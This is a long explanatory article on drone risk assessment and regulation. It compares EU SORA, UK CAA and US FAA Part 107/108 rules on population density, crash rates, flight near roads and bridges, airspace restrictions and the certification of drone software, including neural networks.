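The next step in SORA covers a drone that flies away beyond the buffer. The area to assess extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the delivery drone that is 5.4 kilometres. Because a runaway drone could go in any direction, this step uses the average population density instead of the highest. It sets a requirement for low, medium or high "containment", the systems and procedures that stop the drone from leaving its area. At SAIL III, a drone of this size that could not get through a roof needs only low containment if the average density is under 50,000 people per square kilometre and there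 is no gathering of more than 40,000 people within a kilometre. A crowd of 30,000 at a football ground 500 metres away would not raise the requirement.

Finally, the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives. They include the competence of the operator and the manufacturer, maintenance, the radio link, training, crew fitness, outside services and bad weather. The required robustness rises with the SAIL, but not at the same rate for every objective. Flight procedures need high robustness from SAIL III. Designing for system safety and reliability is optional at SAIL I and II, needs low robustness at SAIL III and needs high robustness only from SAIL V. The operator is responsible for showing that it meets all 17 objectives, even when the designer or a training company supplies the evidence. It submits everything to the authority as a single safety case.

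### How the British version differs

Britain uses the same tables for ground risk and SAIL, so the delivery drone would have the same ground risk class over a British suburb. The air risk charts differ. In the EU's chart, the class depends on the drone's height and whether the land below is urban or rural. The UK CAA starts every flight in ordinary uncontrolled airspace at ARC-c, even below 500 feet, because crewed aircraft may fly that low without warning or any means of electronic detection. A small drone over an empty moor can therefore start at SAIL IV, and its operator must show that few aircraft fly there to lower the level.

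British rules also give operators less freedom to choose where they fly out of sight. In the EU, an operator that proves it can assess new sites correctly may receive an authorisation that is not limited to particular locations. In Britain that option exists only for flights within sight. For BVLOS flights, the authorisation lists specific areas, and the operator needs the CAA's approval to add others. Operators that want one person to fly several drones at once must contact the CAA before applying, because such flights need an additional application or a policy that the CAA has not yet released. This particularly affects delivery companies, whose business depends on one employee watching many aircraft.

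The EU is stricter on one of the 17 objectives, designing essential components to an airworthiness standard. It requires medium robustness at SAIL IV and high at SAIL V, while the British text in force until October 2026 required only low and medium.

The UK CAA revised its version in *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026), dated 3 July, and scheduled the new main text for 1 October. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, an operator can now lower its ground risk class if software or a mechanical device limits the drone's speed. The EU text uses the highest speed the designer allows, because a limit on flying speed may not hold once the drone is out of control. The British change is reasonable for a mechanical limiter but harder to justify for software, because the software may be what failed.

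The revision also includes a method for calculating whether a drone would break through a roof, and it recognises industry standards for parachutes. For low containment, the operator now only has to declare that it complies.

### Population density under Part 108

Part 108, as proposed in August 2025, would require less calculation from the operator. The FAA would sort the land into five categories of population density. According to *New FAA Regulations*, a guide from the training company Drone U, these run from isolated areas in Category 1 to dense city centres in Category 5, and flights in the higher categories would need better technology for keeping aircraft apart and a more thorough approval. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) explains that the reference map would be LandScan USA, a population dataset from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

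The category would help determine whether the operator needs a permit or a certificate. Permits would come with limits on population density, aircraft weight and fleet size, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Operators flying over more populous areas or with larger fleets would need a certificate. The weight limit for a permit would be 1,320 pounds for agricultural drones but only 55 pounds for delivery drones, which makes sense because a crop sprayer usually has nobody beneath it. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is too heavy for a permit, so it would need a certificate wherever it flew.

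The stricter rules described earlier for avoiding other aircraft over the densest populations depend on the same categories, so these categories limit collisions in the air as well as harm on the ground.

No category would permit flight over an open-air assembly. PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*, a summary of the proposal, lists the ban among the measures against ground risk, alongside the density categories and restrictions on hazardous cargo. The ban is stricter than SORA, whose table includes densities above 50,000 people per square kilometre for drones of up to 3 metres. It is also stricter than Part 107, which lets some small drones hover over a concert. The ban can work only if the operator checks for events or the drone can recognise a crowd, because a population map will not show a street party that began an hour ago.

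SORA's main tables have no equivalent to the limit on fleet size. That limit restricts total flight hours over a community, which a target per flight hour does not.

### Maps that miss people, and maps that exaggerate

Census data record where people live, but most people spend the day somewhere else. EASA acknowledges that maps based on such data can show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated even if they are busy for part of the day. If an industrial estate has no residents but 3,000 workers per square kilometre at 11 a.m., the map would place the delivery drone in class 3 when it should be in class 6. In ARC-b, that would result in SAIL II instead of SAIL V.

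EASA replies that authorities can require maps that mark where census figures are probably wrong and correct them. An operator that flies over such an area only when it is empty may then receive a larger reduction than usual. Operators may also submit better data, such as satellite images or site inspections. This helps, but operators have a much stronger reason to look for errors that overstate the population than for errors that understate it. Authorities therefore need to look for understatements themselves. The British guidance partly addresses these by describing areas according to their use, so that a popular tourist attraction or a festival has a density even if nobody lives there.

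Coarse maps also understate the density of crowds. If 1,000 people fill a square that measures 200 metres on each side, the density is 25,000 per square kilometre. A map with one-kilometre cells would show it as 1,000 if the rest of the district were empty. The suggested cell size for flights up to 500 feet is 200 metres. Dronedesk's *SORA population density calculations* explains that the choice of map rests on JARUS's assumption that a failing drone comes down at an angle of 30 degrees. From a height of 120 metres, it could therefore land about 208 metres away.

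Other critics think SORA overstates the risk. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, argues that the new density method can still produce an artificially high SAIL and make approval hard to obtain. The rule that the densest part of the route determines the class can have that effect. If a drone spends 95 per cent of its time over 50 people per square kilometre and 5 per cent over 2,500, the average is about 170, yet the operator must use 2,500. The rule is defensible because it protects the people in the dense part, who are no safer because the rest of the route is sparsely populated. Operators can also avoid the problem by flying around the dense area.

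Shelley, in *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*, objected to an earlier version of SORA because its risk class keeps rising even when the chance of death does not. If a drone is already certain to kill the person it hits, a larger one is no more lethal to that person, but it may hit more people. The formula accounts for this through the area struck. SORA 2.5 lets operators calculate that area for their own aircraft if the standard table seems too harsh. One commenter warned EASA that its calculation method is not always conservative and suggested restricting it to certain SAILs. EASA clarified its definitions but did not accept that the area depends on the SAIL, because it regards the area as a property of the drone.

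### Estimating a crash rate from few flight hours

The crash rate is the hardest term to establish. If a drone's true rate is λ crashes per hour, the chance that it flies n hours without a crash is about e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. Flying n hours without a crash therefore rules out only rates above 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

A company with 10,000 hours and no crashes can rule out crash rates above 300 per million hours. The limit in the suburban example was four. To show that it meets that limit, the company would need 750,000 hours without a crash, which would take a hundred drones flying eight hours a day more than two and a half years. Any major change to the aircraft or its software during that time would weaken the evidence, because the earlier hours would have been flown with a different version.

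SORA mostly requires other evidence: how the company designed and maintains the drone, how it trains the crew, and what happens when something fails. EASA describes the 17 objectives as the accumulated experience of many experts. This is a sensible way to approve a new aircraft, but it relies on experts to judge that a drone meeting the objectives for SAIL III will lose control rarely enough for SAIL III. Only large numbers of flight hours can confirm that judgment.

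Parachutes and shelter make the problem more manageable. With both, the allowable rate in the example was 400 crashes per million hours, and 7,500 hours without a crash would be enough to support it. The parachute must then be reliable, but engineers can test it by cutting the power on purpose, whereas they cannot deliberately cause a failure they have not foreseen. About 30 successful openings in a row would show, with the same confidence, that the parachute fails no more than one time in ten. The tests would have to include the low heights and awkward angles of real accidents.

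### Faults shared by a whole fleet

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how deaths cluster. If a faulty software update disabled 100 drones at once while they were flying over suburbs like the one in the example, the expected toll would be 25 deaths, at 0.25 per crash. If this happened once in 25 million flight hours, the average would be one death per million hours, the same as for 100 separate crashes spread over the same period. The public and the regulator would hardly regard the two as equivalent.

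Shared faults also weaken the evidence from flight hours. A hundred drones that run the same code can fly for years without meeting a condition that makes it fail, such as a particular error in satellite navigation signals. When that condition occurs, it may affect all of them at once. Their combined hours are good evidence about worn motors, which fail one at a time, but much poorer evidence about software.

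The main text of SORA 2.5 mentions shared failures only for drones that fly in formation, such as those in light shows. For these flights, EASA recommends that the operator examine such failures and adapt the assessment in consultation with the authority. The same advice would suit a delivery fleet, whose drones fly separate routes but may depend on identical software. Britain treats flights with several drones per pilot separately, so the CAA could ask about shared failures when it assesses them. Part 108's fleet limits for permit holders would cap the number of aircraft that one fault could bring down. Operators can reduce the danger further by installing an update on a few drones first and waiting before they install it on the rest.

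## Rules for flying near roads, bridges and power lines

Motorways usually look empty on population maps, but a road that carries 50,000 vehicles a day at 100 kilometres per hour has about 21 vehicles per kilometre on average. If the road is 30 metres wide and each vehicle holds 1.5 people, the density is about 1,000 people per square kilometre, enough to put even a small drone in SORA's ground risk class 5. Regulators are strict about flight above this traffic but more lenient about flight close beside a bridge or power line, because crewed aircraft seldom go there. Someone inspecting a busy bridge has to deal with both approaches on the same flight.

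### Flight over moving vehicles

In the United States, the eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* allows a small drone to fly over people in moving vehicles only if it meets the requirements of one of the four categories for flight over people. A drone in Categories 1 to 3 must either stay over a closed site where everyone in a vehicle has had notice of the flight, or avoid "sustained flight" above vehicles on open roads. A Category 4 drone must follow the operating limits that come with its airworthiness certificate. A drone in none of the categories needs a waiver to cross a lane of moving traffic.

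When the FAA adopted this rule in 2021, it defined vehicles to include trains, boats, rollercoasters and bicycles. It included bicycles because they can move faster than the speed the agency assumed when it set the limits for flight over people. A Category 2 drone may therefore hover over a pedestrian on an open street but not over a cyclist riding past.

A closed site needs barriers, staff or both to prevent people from wandering in. The pilot must verify that the people in vehicles there have had notice. Signs, a briefing or a letter count as notice, even if the letter arrived months earlier. On an open road, the FAA instead relies on the drone spending little time above vehicles. A drone that crosses a 30-metre road at 10 metres per second is above it for three seconds. Hovering there for ten minutes would make that time 200 times as long.

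The FAA declined to require any particular height or angle for crossing a road. It left that judgment to the pilot, who should consider the type of road, the traffic and obstructions such as power lines and signs. On an autonomous drone, the route-planning software makes most of that judgment, so someone has to build in a preference for short crossings. A drone that crosses at 10 degrees to the road spends almost six times as long above it as one that crosses at a right angle.

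A vehicle's speed makes a collision with a drone worse. If a car travelling at 70 miles per hour hits a 250-gram drone that is falling straight down, the car's forward motion alone gives an impact energy of about 122 joules, nearly three times the drone's kinetic energy at 19 metres per second. Motorcyclists have only a helmet to protect them from such an impact, which a car's windscreen may absorb.

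A driver distracted by a drone can do more harm than the drone itself. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who looks up for two seconds travels more than 60 metres without watching the road. If she brakes or swerves, she may hit people who were nowhere near the drone. The injury limits in Categories 1 to 3 do not cover this danger. Warning drivers about the drone reduces it, and the FAA cited drivers' awareness as a reason for allowing longer flights over closed sites.

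Under Part 107, any small drone may fly over people in a stationary vehicle that gives reasonable protection from a falling drone. A pilot hovering lawfully over cars stopped at a red light could therefore break the rule when the cars start moving.

The EU drone regulation has no separate rule for moving vehicles, so the open category's distances from uninvolved people apply to almost every passing driver. People are uninvolved if they are not taking part in the flight or do not know the operator's safety instructions. The British Drone Code explicitly includes people in cars, lorries, trains and boats in its minimum distances. A pilot whose drone must stay 50 metres from uninvolved people cannot cross a busy road by waiting for a gap of a few seconds, although an American pilot with a Category 2 drone may cross without waiting.

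### Shielded flight in the United States

Aviation regulators call a drone's flight "shielded" when it is within a few metres of a structure such as a bridge or a pylon. Most pilots avoid this airspace because they would risk hitting the structure, so there is less need for a person to watch for other aircraft.

Part 107 usually limits drones to 400 feet above the ground, but within 400 feet of a structure they may fly up to 400 feet above the structure's top. Even near a structure, flying out of the pilot's sight requires a waiver. According to the eCFR, an applicant has to describe the flight completely and justify its safety, and the FAA may add conditions. Bridge inspectors can apply, but the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for companies that carry other people's goods for payment, which excludes delivery companies. In 2020 the FAA granted a waiver to North Carolina's transport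 department to inspect bridges with drones that the pilot could not see.

Shielding only partly replaces a watching pilot. Part 107 requires the pilot or observer to see the drone in order to know its location, attitude, height and direction, to look out for other aircraft, and to make sure that it endangers nobody. A nearby structure helps with avoiding other aircraft, but it does not protect people under the bridge, so the applicant needs another way to protect them, such as closing the footpath.

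The August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would replace much of this case-by-case argument with a general rule. A drone would have the right of way over crewed aircraft within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. The rule would especially suit long structures, since an inspection may stretch for dozens of miles, according to CSIS.

Helicopter crews dispute the premise that crewed aircraft rarely use the shielded strip along power lines. T&D World's *Safeguarding Human Flight Amid Drone Expansion* describes utility helicopters that work there every day on construction, maintenance and inspection. They fly slowly among wires, with little room to move aside for a drone. Electric utilities have an interest in both helicopter safety and wider drone use. *Comments on Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), from four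 utility trade associations (APPA, EEI, LPPC and NRECA), supported wider drone use because drones help utilities inspect and maintain the grid safely.

The helicopter crews' objection is strong for power lines but weaker for the underside of a bridge, where no helicopter can fly. Even for power lines, it would be much weaker if drone operators had to check with the line's owner before each flight, since the owner normally knows when it has sent a helicopter. Such coordination is still a weak point. Ryan mentions that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

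### Atypical air environments in Britain

The British term for the same idea is "atypical air environment". The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in an Atypical Air Environment* (2025) describes it as airspace with far fewer crewed aircraft because structures on the ground are close by. Its examples are airspace within 100 feet of a building or other structure, within 50 feet of a road, railway or power line, and up to 50 feet above private property such as an industrial site. Operators can propose other places or greater distances if they have evidence to support them.

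A drone in such a place can fly BVLOS without a detect and avoid system and without airspace reserved for it. But the CAA does not assume that the air is empty. Air ambulances, police helicopters, military aircraft and the infrastructure owners' own helicopters all fly low, and some may land almost anywhere without permission. The operator must therefore consider several further precautions and show why it can do without any that it leaves out:

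- It publishes the flight in advance, normally through an official notice to pilots, and contacts local flyers such as air ambulances and gliding clubs.
- The drone broadcasts its position on 978 MHz and receives signals from other aircraft on both 978 and 1090 MHz.
- The drone shows bright anti-collision lights by day and night.
- Software or another system keeps the drone inside the approved area.
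- In controlled airspace, the operator coordinates with air traffic control.

The remote pilot also needs a certificate for this kind of flight. The requirements include 50 logged hours of flying within sight, at least five hours of BVLOS instruction and a practical test with two flights of at least 30 minutes each.

The CAA's *Operating within an Atypical Air Environment (AAE)* (2026) explains how applicants can prove their case with maps, cross-sections and satellite images. Its most demanding condition is that the whole operational volume, including the contingency and emergency buffers, must fit inside the atypical environment. Around a bridge, a firm that needs 40 feet of buffer can plan to fly no farther than 60 feet from the structure. The drone's emergency behaviour must not take it outside the environment either. Many drones respond to a lost radio link by climbing and flying straight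 home, which would take them outside while nobody could control them. Their operators would have to reprogram them, perhaps to land on a prepared spot beside a pier.

The policy covers only the risk to other aircraft. The CAA warns that flying close to infrastructure will probably increase some of the risk to people on the ground, which the operator must assess separately. A successful case can lower the air risk from ARC-c, the starting class for British flights in uncontrolled airspace, to ARC-a. Over an empty moor, that can reduce the overall SAIL from IV to I or II. But a small drone over the motorway described above is in ground risk class 5, where the SAIL remains IV. The operator saves the cost of a detect and avoid system but has to meet nearly the same safety objectives as before.

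Unmanned Airspace reports that operators can currently fly BVLOS routinely in Britain only under this policy or with an individually argued safety case. It also reports that the regulator does not consider current arrangements adequate for widespread commercial use. In July, the CAA (2026) set out scenarios in which several operators share an atypical environment. Sharing weakens the original argument, because a bridge that keeps helicopters away does not keep other drones away.

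### Inspecting a highway bridge

Suppose an engineering firm has to inspect an American suspension bridge that is three-quarters of a mile long, with 500-foot towers and 60,000 vehicles crossing it a day. A railway and a footpath run beneath one end, boats pass below the main span, and an airport is two miles away. The firm's drone weighs 8 pounds and belongs to none of the four categories. The table lists what the firm needs under Part 107 and ordinary property and highway law.

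| Part of the job | What the firm needs | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Any flight | A certified remote pilot and a registered drone | FAA |
| Entering the bridge or its banks | Consent to enter, launch and work there | Bridge owner and neighbouring landowners |
| Flying in the airport's controlled airspace | Authorisation before the flight | Air traffic control |
| Flying behind piers | Observers who can see the drone, or a line-of-sight waiver | FAA, for the waiver |
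| Flying over moving road vehicles, trains or boats | A moving-vehicle waiver, or a drone that qualifies for a category | FAA, for the waiver |
| Stopping traffic | A closure permit and a traffic control plan | Highway agency |
| Working on railway land | Consent and usually a railway safety escort | Railway company |

The FAA's Part 107 does not require the bridge owner's consent for a flight, so a pilot who took off from a public park and photographed the bridge from the side would not need it under that rule. The inspectors need consent to enter the site, close lanes and use the owner's drawings. Their contract with the owner is also the natural place to settle who checks for maintenance crews, who can stop the flight and who pays for damage.

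Flying under the deck is easier because the drone does not pass over cars. The firm can wait for gaps between boats and trains, and station people to keep walkers off the footpath. The piers are harder because they hide the drone. Observers on both banks may be enough if they can stay in constant contact with the pilot and one of them always has the drone in view. If a stretch remains hidden from everyone, the firm needs a waiver, and can argue that the bridge shields the drone from other aircraft.

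To photograph the towers and main cables, the drone has to hover above the lanes. A lighter drone in Category 2 could cross the traffic but not hover over it. The firm could apply for a waiver from the moving-vehicle rule, for which the FAA (2023) has separate guidance. It could instead make the bridge a closed site, but it would then have to notify 60,000 people a day and would still need a drone that qualifies for one of the categories. The simplest solution is probably to close the road for a few hours at night. With nobody underneath, any small drone may fly there if it has an anti-collision light and the pilot has completed night-flight training.

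Part 107 would let the drone rise to 900 feet, which is 400 feet above the towers, but air traffic control may set a much lower limit so close to an airport. If the drone does more than $500 of damage to the bridge, the remote pilot must report it to the FAA within ten days. Product liability law determines whether the owner can recover the cost from the drone's manufacturer.

In Britain, the same firm could base its application for the specific category on the atypical environment policy if it stayed within 100 feet of the bridge. The CAA would expect the firm to contact the bridge's owner early and to record the agreed precautions in its risk assessment. The bridge's concrete and steel can block the satellite signals that many drones use to stay inside their approved area, and can weaken the drone's position broadcasts. The CAA asks applicants to consider how nearby infrastructure affects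 those broadcasts. The firm would therefore need to test the required equipment under the deck as well as in an open field.

### Who may close the air over infrastructure

Owners of bridges and power stations often want to keep other people's drones away. In the United States, section 2209 of a 2016 aviation act required the FAA to create a process for them to request flight restrictions, but the agency took nearly ten years to propose one. The FAA's *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), published on 6 May, would let owners and operators of certain fixed sites apply for an "unmanned aircraft flight restriction". According to NATA's *FAA Extends Comment Period on Proposed Drone Restrictions Near Fixed-Site Facilities* (2026), the agency extended the comment deadline by a month, to 5 August.

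Few roads or power lines would qualify. A highway bridge or tunnel would need to carry at least 50,000 vehicles a day and be at least half a mile long, so the suspension bridge in the example would be eligible but most of the country's more than 600,000 bridges would not. The electricity criteria cover large power stations and substations of at least 500 kilovolts, or 345 in the main Texas grid, but do not include the lines between them. Railway companies asked for restrictions over about 140,000 miles of track and 50 feet to either side. The FAA refused because closing that much airspace would conflict with its duty to preserve public access.

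A restriction would have to stay within the applicant's property lines and would normally stop at 400 feet. The applicant would have to show a real need, explain what it had already done to protect itself, and install receivers that pick up drones' Remote ID signals. All the site's owners would have to agree on the application.

Even then, an ordinary restriction, which the FAA calls a "virtual no trespassing sign", would mainly keep out hobbyists. Operators under Part 107, Part 108 and Part 135 could still enter if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and the FAA, and crossed as quickly as practicable. The site manager could not refuse the flight. A stricter version, for sites that face a credible threat, would require permission from both the FAA and the government agency responsible for the site.

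The proposal fits bridge inspections badly because it requires drones to cross quickly, while an inspection drone hovers for long periods. The FAA recognised the problem and asked whether its wording leaves enough room for inspections. An exception for flights that the bridge's owner orders would solve it with little downside, because the owner is the one the restriction protects.

The restriction would also do little against a determined attacker. In July 2020, officials found a drone near a substation in Pennsylvania. It trailed a thick copper wire and had apparently been modified to cause a short circuit. The FAA concedes that a restriction would do little against such attackers but expects it to help the police tell lawful flights from suspicious ones.

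In the EU, each member state decides where drones may fly. Article 15 of the drone regulation lets it create geographical zones for safety, security, privacy or environmental reasons. Within a zone, it can ban drones, require permission or admit only drones with certain equipment. It must publish the zones in a digital format that drones' software can use. Germany uses these powers to protect roads. Within 100 metres of a motorway or another federal trunk road, a drone operator generally needs the consent of the responsible body, unless the drone stays more than 10 metres to the side and flies lower than its distance from the road. A German road authority can therefore refuse consent for many flights that an American bridge owner could not prevent.

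Several American states have passed their own bans. Texas makes it an offence to fly a drone below 400 feet over certain critical facilities, including refineries and substations, with exceptions for flights that have the owner's consent and for commercial flights that comply with FAA rules. Press photographers challenged the law, but a federal appeals court upheld it in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2023) and rejected the argument that federal law overrides it. The FAA holds that states may not regulate aviation safety or the efficient use of airspace, but are generally free to pass other laws, even ones that affect aviation. Under that test, a ban meant to protect a refinery's security could be valid or invalid, depending on whether a court looks at the state's purpose or at the effect on where drones fly.

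### Who controls the air above a road

States own or control much of the land under public roads, and some highway departments have long leased the space above it for buildings. The legal scholar Brent Skorup has proposed that they also lease corridors above roads to drone companies. Roads lead to almost every address, so drones that followed them would rarely fly over private gardens, and their operators would face fewer trespass complaints. Leases would also raise money for the state and let it divide up crowded airspace.

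The legal argument for leasing goes back to *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about military aircraft that flew 83 feet above a chicken farm. The Supreme Court held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can occupy or use, but did not say how high that space extends. Supporters of state control argue that the landowner's space includes the low-altitude air where drones fly, while the FAA claims authority over drone flight from the ground up. The state's claim is also weaker over many roads, because the state holds only a right of way and neighbouring landowners own the soil.

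Apart from the question of who owns the air, federal law gives the public a right of transit through navigable airspace. The FAA rejects state rules on aviation safety and airspace, and maintains that states also may not make rules relating to the prices, routes or services of commercial air carriers, which include companies that deliver under Part 135. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal court used similar reasoning to strike down a Massachusetts city's ban on drone flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission.

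An exclusive lease would be hard to defend against these objections, since it would decide who may fly a particular route. A state could much more easily defend leasing land for launch pads or charging stations, because that leaves the air open to everyone. Leasing routes along highways also creates a safety problem, even where the state owns the land. A drone that follows a highway for miles is above or beside drivers the whole way, while one that crosses it is above them for seconds. A corridor would have to run well to the side of the traffic, where the state may not own the land.

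### Cranes, cables and temporary works

Helicopters stay clear of the structures a drone flies near, but the drone is most likely to hit those same structures. An accurate survey of a bridge may still omit the scaffolding, safety nets and hanging platforms that a repair crew added last week. Cranes appear and move within days, and maps rarely include the cables between houses. Amazon's drones have hit overhead cables and, in Tolleson, Arizona, a crane.

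American law requires builders to tell the FAA about tall structures, mainly to protect crewed aircraft. Under Part 77 of the federal aviation regulations, anyone who plans a structure more than 200 feet high, including a temporary crane, must notify the agency at least 45 days before construction starts. The threshold is lower near airports. Within 20,000 feet of a runway longer than 3,200 feet, it is one foot of height for every 100 feet of distance from the runway. On flat ground 5,000 feet away, for example, a crane taller than 50 feet needs a notice. The FAA then studies whether the structure would endanger aircraft and may recommend lights or markings, but it cannot forbid construction.

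These thresholds exclude many structures that a drone could hit. A 150-foot crane ten miles from the nearest airport needs no notice, yet a delivery drone that descends from 180 feet to release a parcel passes through the same heights. A telephone cable 25 feet above a street almost never requires notice. Even when notice is required, the builder sends it to the FAA, not to drone companies, so it protects a drone only if the operator obtains the data and updates the route in time.

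Part 107 requires the remote pilot to assess hazards on the ground before each flight. That works for a bridge inspection, where the pilot can walk the site and ask the foreman what has changed since yesterday. A company that makes hundreds of deliveries a day can't visit every garden first. It can survey each delivery point once, ask customers about new obstacles and collect crane schedules from builders, but some hazards will appear after the last check.

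The drone's sensors then have to detect the cables, which are hard to see. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it can slow by 5 metres per second every second. At that distance, a cable one centimetre thick is about two-thirds of a pixel wide in a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 90-degree view. The software might still recognise the cable as a long faint line, but poor light or a cluttered background could easily hide it. Flying more slowly near the ground helps, because halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter.

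## How the aircraft and its autonomy software are approved

Before a drone may fly near people, its manufacturer usually has to show that the design is safe. In the simplest process, the manufacturer signs a declaration and the regulator reviews it. The strictest process requires an aviation authority to examine the design, the production and the finished aircraft. Both processes work better for motors, batteries and conventional code than for the neural networks that can help a drone find cables, because nobody can check a network line by line.

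### Self-declaration under Part 108

The August 2025 proposal for Part 108 would not require a traditional airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, manufacturers would instead test their aircraft against industry consensus standards and set operating limits for them. FlightGlobal reports that they would submit a "declaration of compliance", which the FAA would have to approve.

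The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) lists sixteen items that the declaration must contain. The manufacturer identifies the aircraft, specifies which operations it can safely perform, and names the "means of compliance", the standards and test methods that support that judgment. The manufacturer also declares that it has inspected the aircraft, that the aircraft matches the design data, and that a quality assurance system covers production. It promises to run a safety programme after the FAA accepts the aircraft and to correct safety problems through bulletins.

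A manufacturer that buys its obstacle-detection code has to vouch for that code itself, because none of the sixteen items comes from the developer. The proposal is more explicit about traffic management providers, which would have to prove to the FAA that their procedures for updating software meet its requirements.

*Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute, summarizes the technical requirements. Neither a single fault in the power supply nor a failure in the propulsion system may cause a loss of control. The drone must be able to identify and avoid conditions it was not designed for. Its software must work properly and dependably, which is a much vaguer requirement. The manufacturer must also complete at least 150 flight hours of function and reliability testing.

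Those 150 hours provide little evidence about rare crashes. By the 3/n rule used earlier, 150 hours without a crash rule out only rates above 20,000 crashes per million hours, while the limit for the suburban delivery in the SORA example was four. Pilot Institute notes that manufacturers would have to collect flight data, keep it for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request. They would therefore collect much of the evidence while the drones were already flying over people.

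The FAA would do much of its own checking when it decides which standards to accept, before any manufacturer signs a declaration. It already does this for light-sport aircraft, a category of small crewed aircraft. In July 2026 it accepted four standards for them from the standards body ASTM International, with changes of its own. After a manufacturer submits a declaration, the agency could demand unrestricted access to the manufacturer's facilities and data, and could witness tests, but the proposal does not make inspections routine. Under the existing rule for Remote ID, the FAA's *Acceptance of a declaration of compliance* (2021), the agency similarly evaluates what the manufacturer submits and may ask for more documents before it accepts the declaration.

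*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade body AUVSI, welcomes this approach and blames the current patchwork of waivers for slowing innovation. TTD, a federation of American transport unions, wants the FAA to vet the technical capabilities of each aircraft. The unions are probably asking for too much in the case of motors and batteries, since engineers know how to test these parts and a good standard can specify the tests. Their case is stronger for learned software, because a declaration is only as informative as the standard behind it, and the standards for neural networks in aircraft are still immature.

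Acceptance would also depend on where the drone was made, so a drone could be excluded even if it were as safe as an accepted one. Pilot Institute reports that the manufacturer must be in the United States or in a country whose airworthiness agreement with the United States covers uncrewed aircraft, which would exclude the Chinese company DJI.

### Design verification and full certification

In Europe, EASA carries out a "design verification" at SAIL IV. This falls between the designer's own statement, which is allowed at SAIL III, and the type certificate required at SAIL V. The applicant and EASA first agree which technical requirements apply to the drone and how the applicant will show that it meets them. EASA then reviews the analyses and test results and may witness tests. If EASA is satisfied, it issues a design verification report, which states the conditions under which its findings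 hold. An operator attaches the report to its application.

The report covers the design but does not certify the factory or each drone it builds. The applicant can also ask EASA to verify only one feature, such as a parachute or the system that keeps the drone inside its area. This suits an operator that needs credit for its parachute, but a reader who sees "verified by EASA" in a brochure should check which feature EASA verified.

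Britain has a similar arrangement called the SAIL mark. An assessor recognised by the CAA examines the technical evidence for a design, and several operators can then rely on the same result.

For full certification, the authority issues a type certificate for the design, approves production, and issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The drone maker Matternet received the first American type certificate for a delivery drone in 2022. The criteria that the FAA proposed for such drones in 2020 required manufacturers to test probable failures in flight, including a lost radio link, lost GPS, a failed control station and the loss of any critical control part that had no backup. Each test had to take place at the worst moment of the flight, with one pilot responsible for as many aircraft as the design allowed. These tests can show what happens when a part fails, but they are less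 useful for assessing software that works as built and still misinterprets its sensor data.

| Route | What the manufacturer supplies | What the regulator does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Part 108 declaration (proposed) | A signed declaration based on accepted standards | Accepts the standards and approves the declaration; may inspect and witness tests |
| EU design verification | Analyses and test results for the design, or for one feature | Reviews the evidence and reports on the design |
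| Full certification | Complete evidence for design and production | Agrees the requirements, checks compliance, approves production and certifies each aircraft |

When the Law Commission began its review, Britain could not offer full certification because no certification specifications for drones existed. The law applied the "applicable" parts of three regulations written for crewed aircraft, but nobody had specified which parts those were. New international standards for remotely piloted aircraft were due to apply from 26 November 2026. The Commission expects the UK to adopt them, so it recommended no further change in the law. The CAA will still have to write detailed specifications, and manufacturers will not be able to plan projects around them for some time.

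### Why the usual method fails for a neural network

The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C, which US and European regulators recognise. Small drones do not always have to meet it, but it shows what aviation authorities normally expect. Under the standard, engineers write down each requirement, such as "if the battery falls below 20 per cent, fly to the nearest landing site", and record which lines of code implement it and which tests check those lines. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code and any line of code back to its requirement.

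The standard also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. If the tests never reach a line, either a test is missing or the line has no purpose. The requirement gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. Suppose the drone releases its parcel only if it is low enough and the garden is clear. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

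A neural network that recognises wires consists of millions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusted during training until the network's answers matched the labels on a large set of images. No particular weight implements a requirement such as detecting any cable thicker than six millimetres at 60 metres in daylight, so a reviewer cannot trace the requirement to the part of the network that meets it. Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either. The program performs the same multiplications whatever a picture shows, so processing a single photograph can run nearly every line. The tests could cover all of the code and still include no picture of a cable against a bright sky.

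Updates to a neural network are also harder to test. When engineers correct a conventional program, they can usually identify which tests the change affects. If they retrain a network on pictures of cranes, the training may alter every weight, and the new version may miss cables that the old one detected, so they have to repeat all the tests.

### Evidence about the training data

EASA's approach replaces the missing trace with evidence about how the developer trained and tested the network. EASA calls this "learning assurance" and set it out in guidance, the second edition of which appeared in March 2024. In November 2025 it published its first formal rule proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. That proposal contains general requirements for trustworthy AI, and EASA planned another to adapt them to each branch of aviation.

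The developer first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is supposed to work. For a wire detector, this includes the cable's thickness and distance, the background, the light and the weather. The developer then has to show that the training and test data cover this domain, that the labels are correct, and that the test images were kept separate from the training images. After training, the developer estimates how well the network will perform on images it has never processed. The developer repeats the checks once the network is running on the drone's computer, because compressing a network to fit a small processor can change its outputs.

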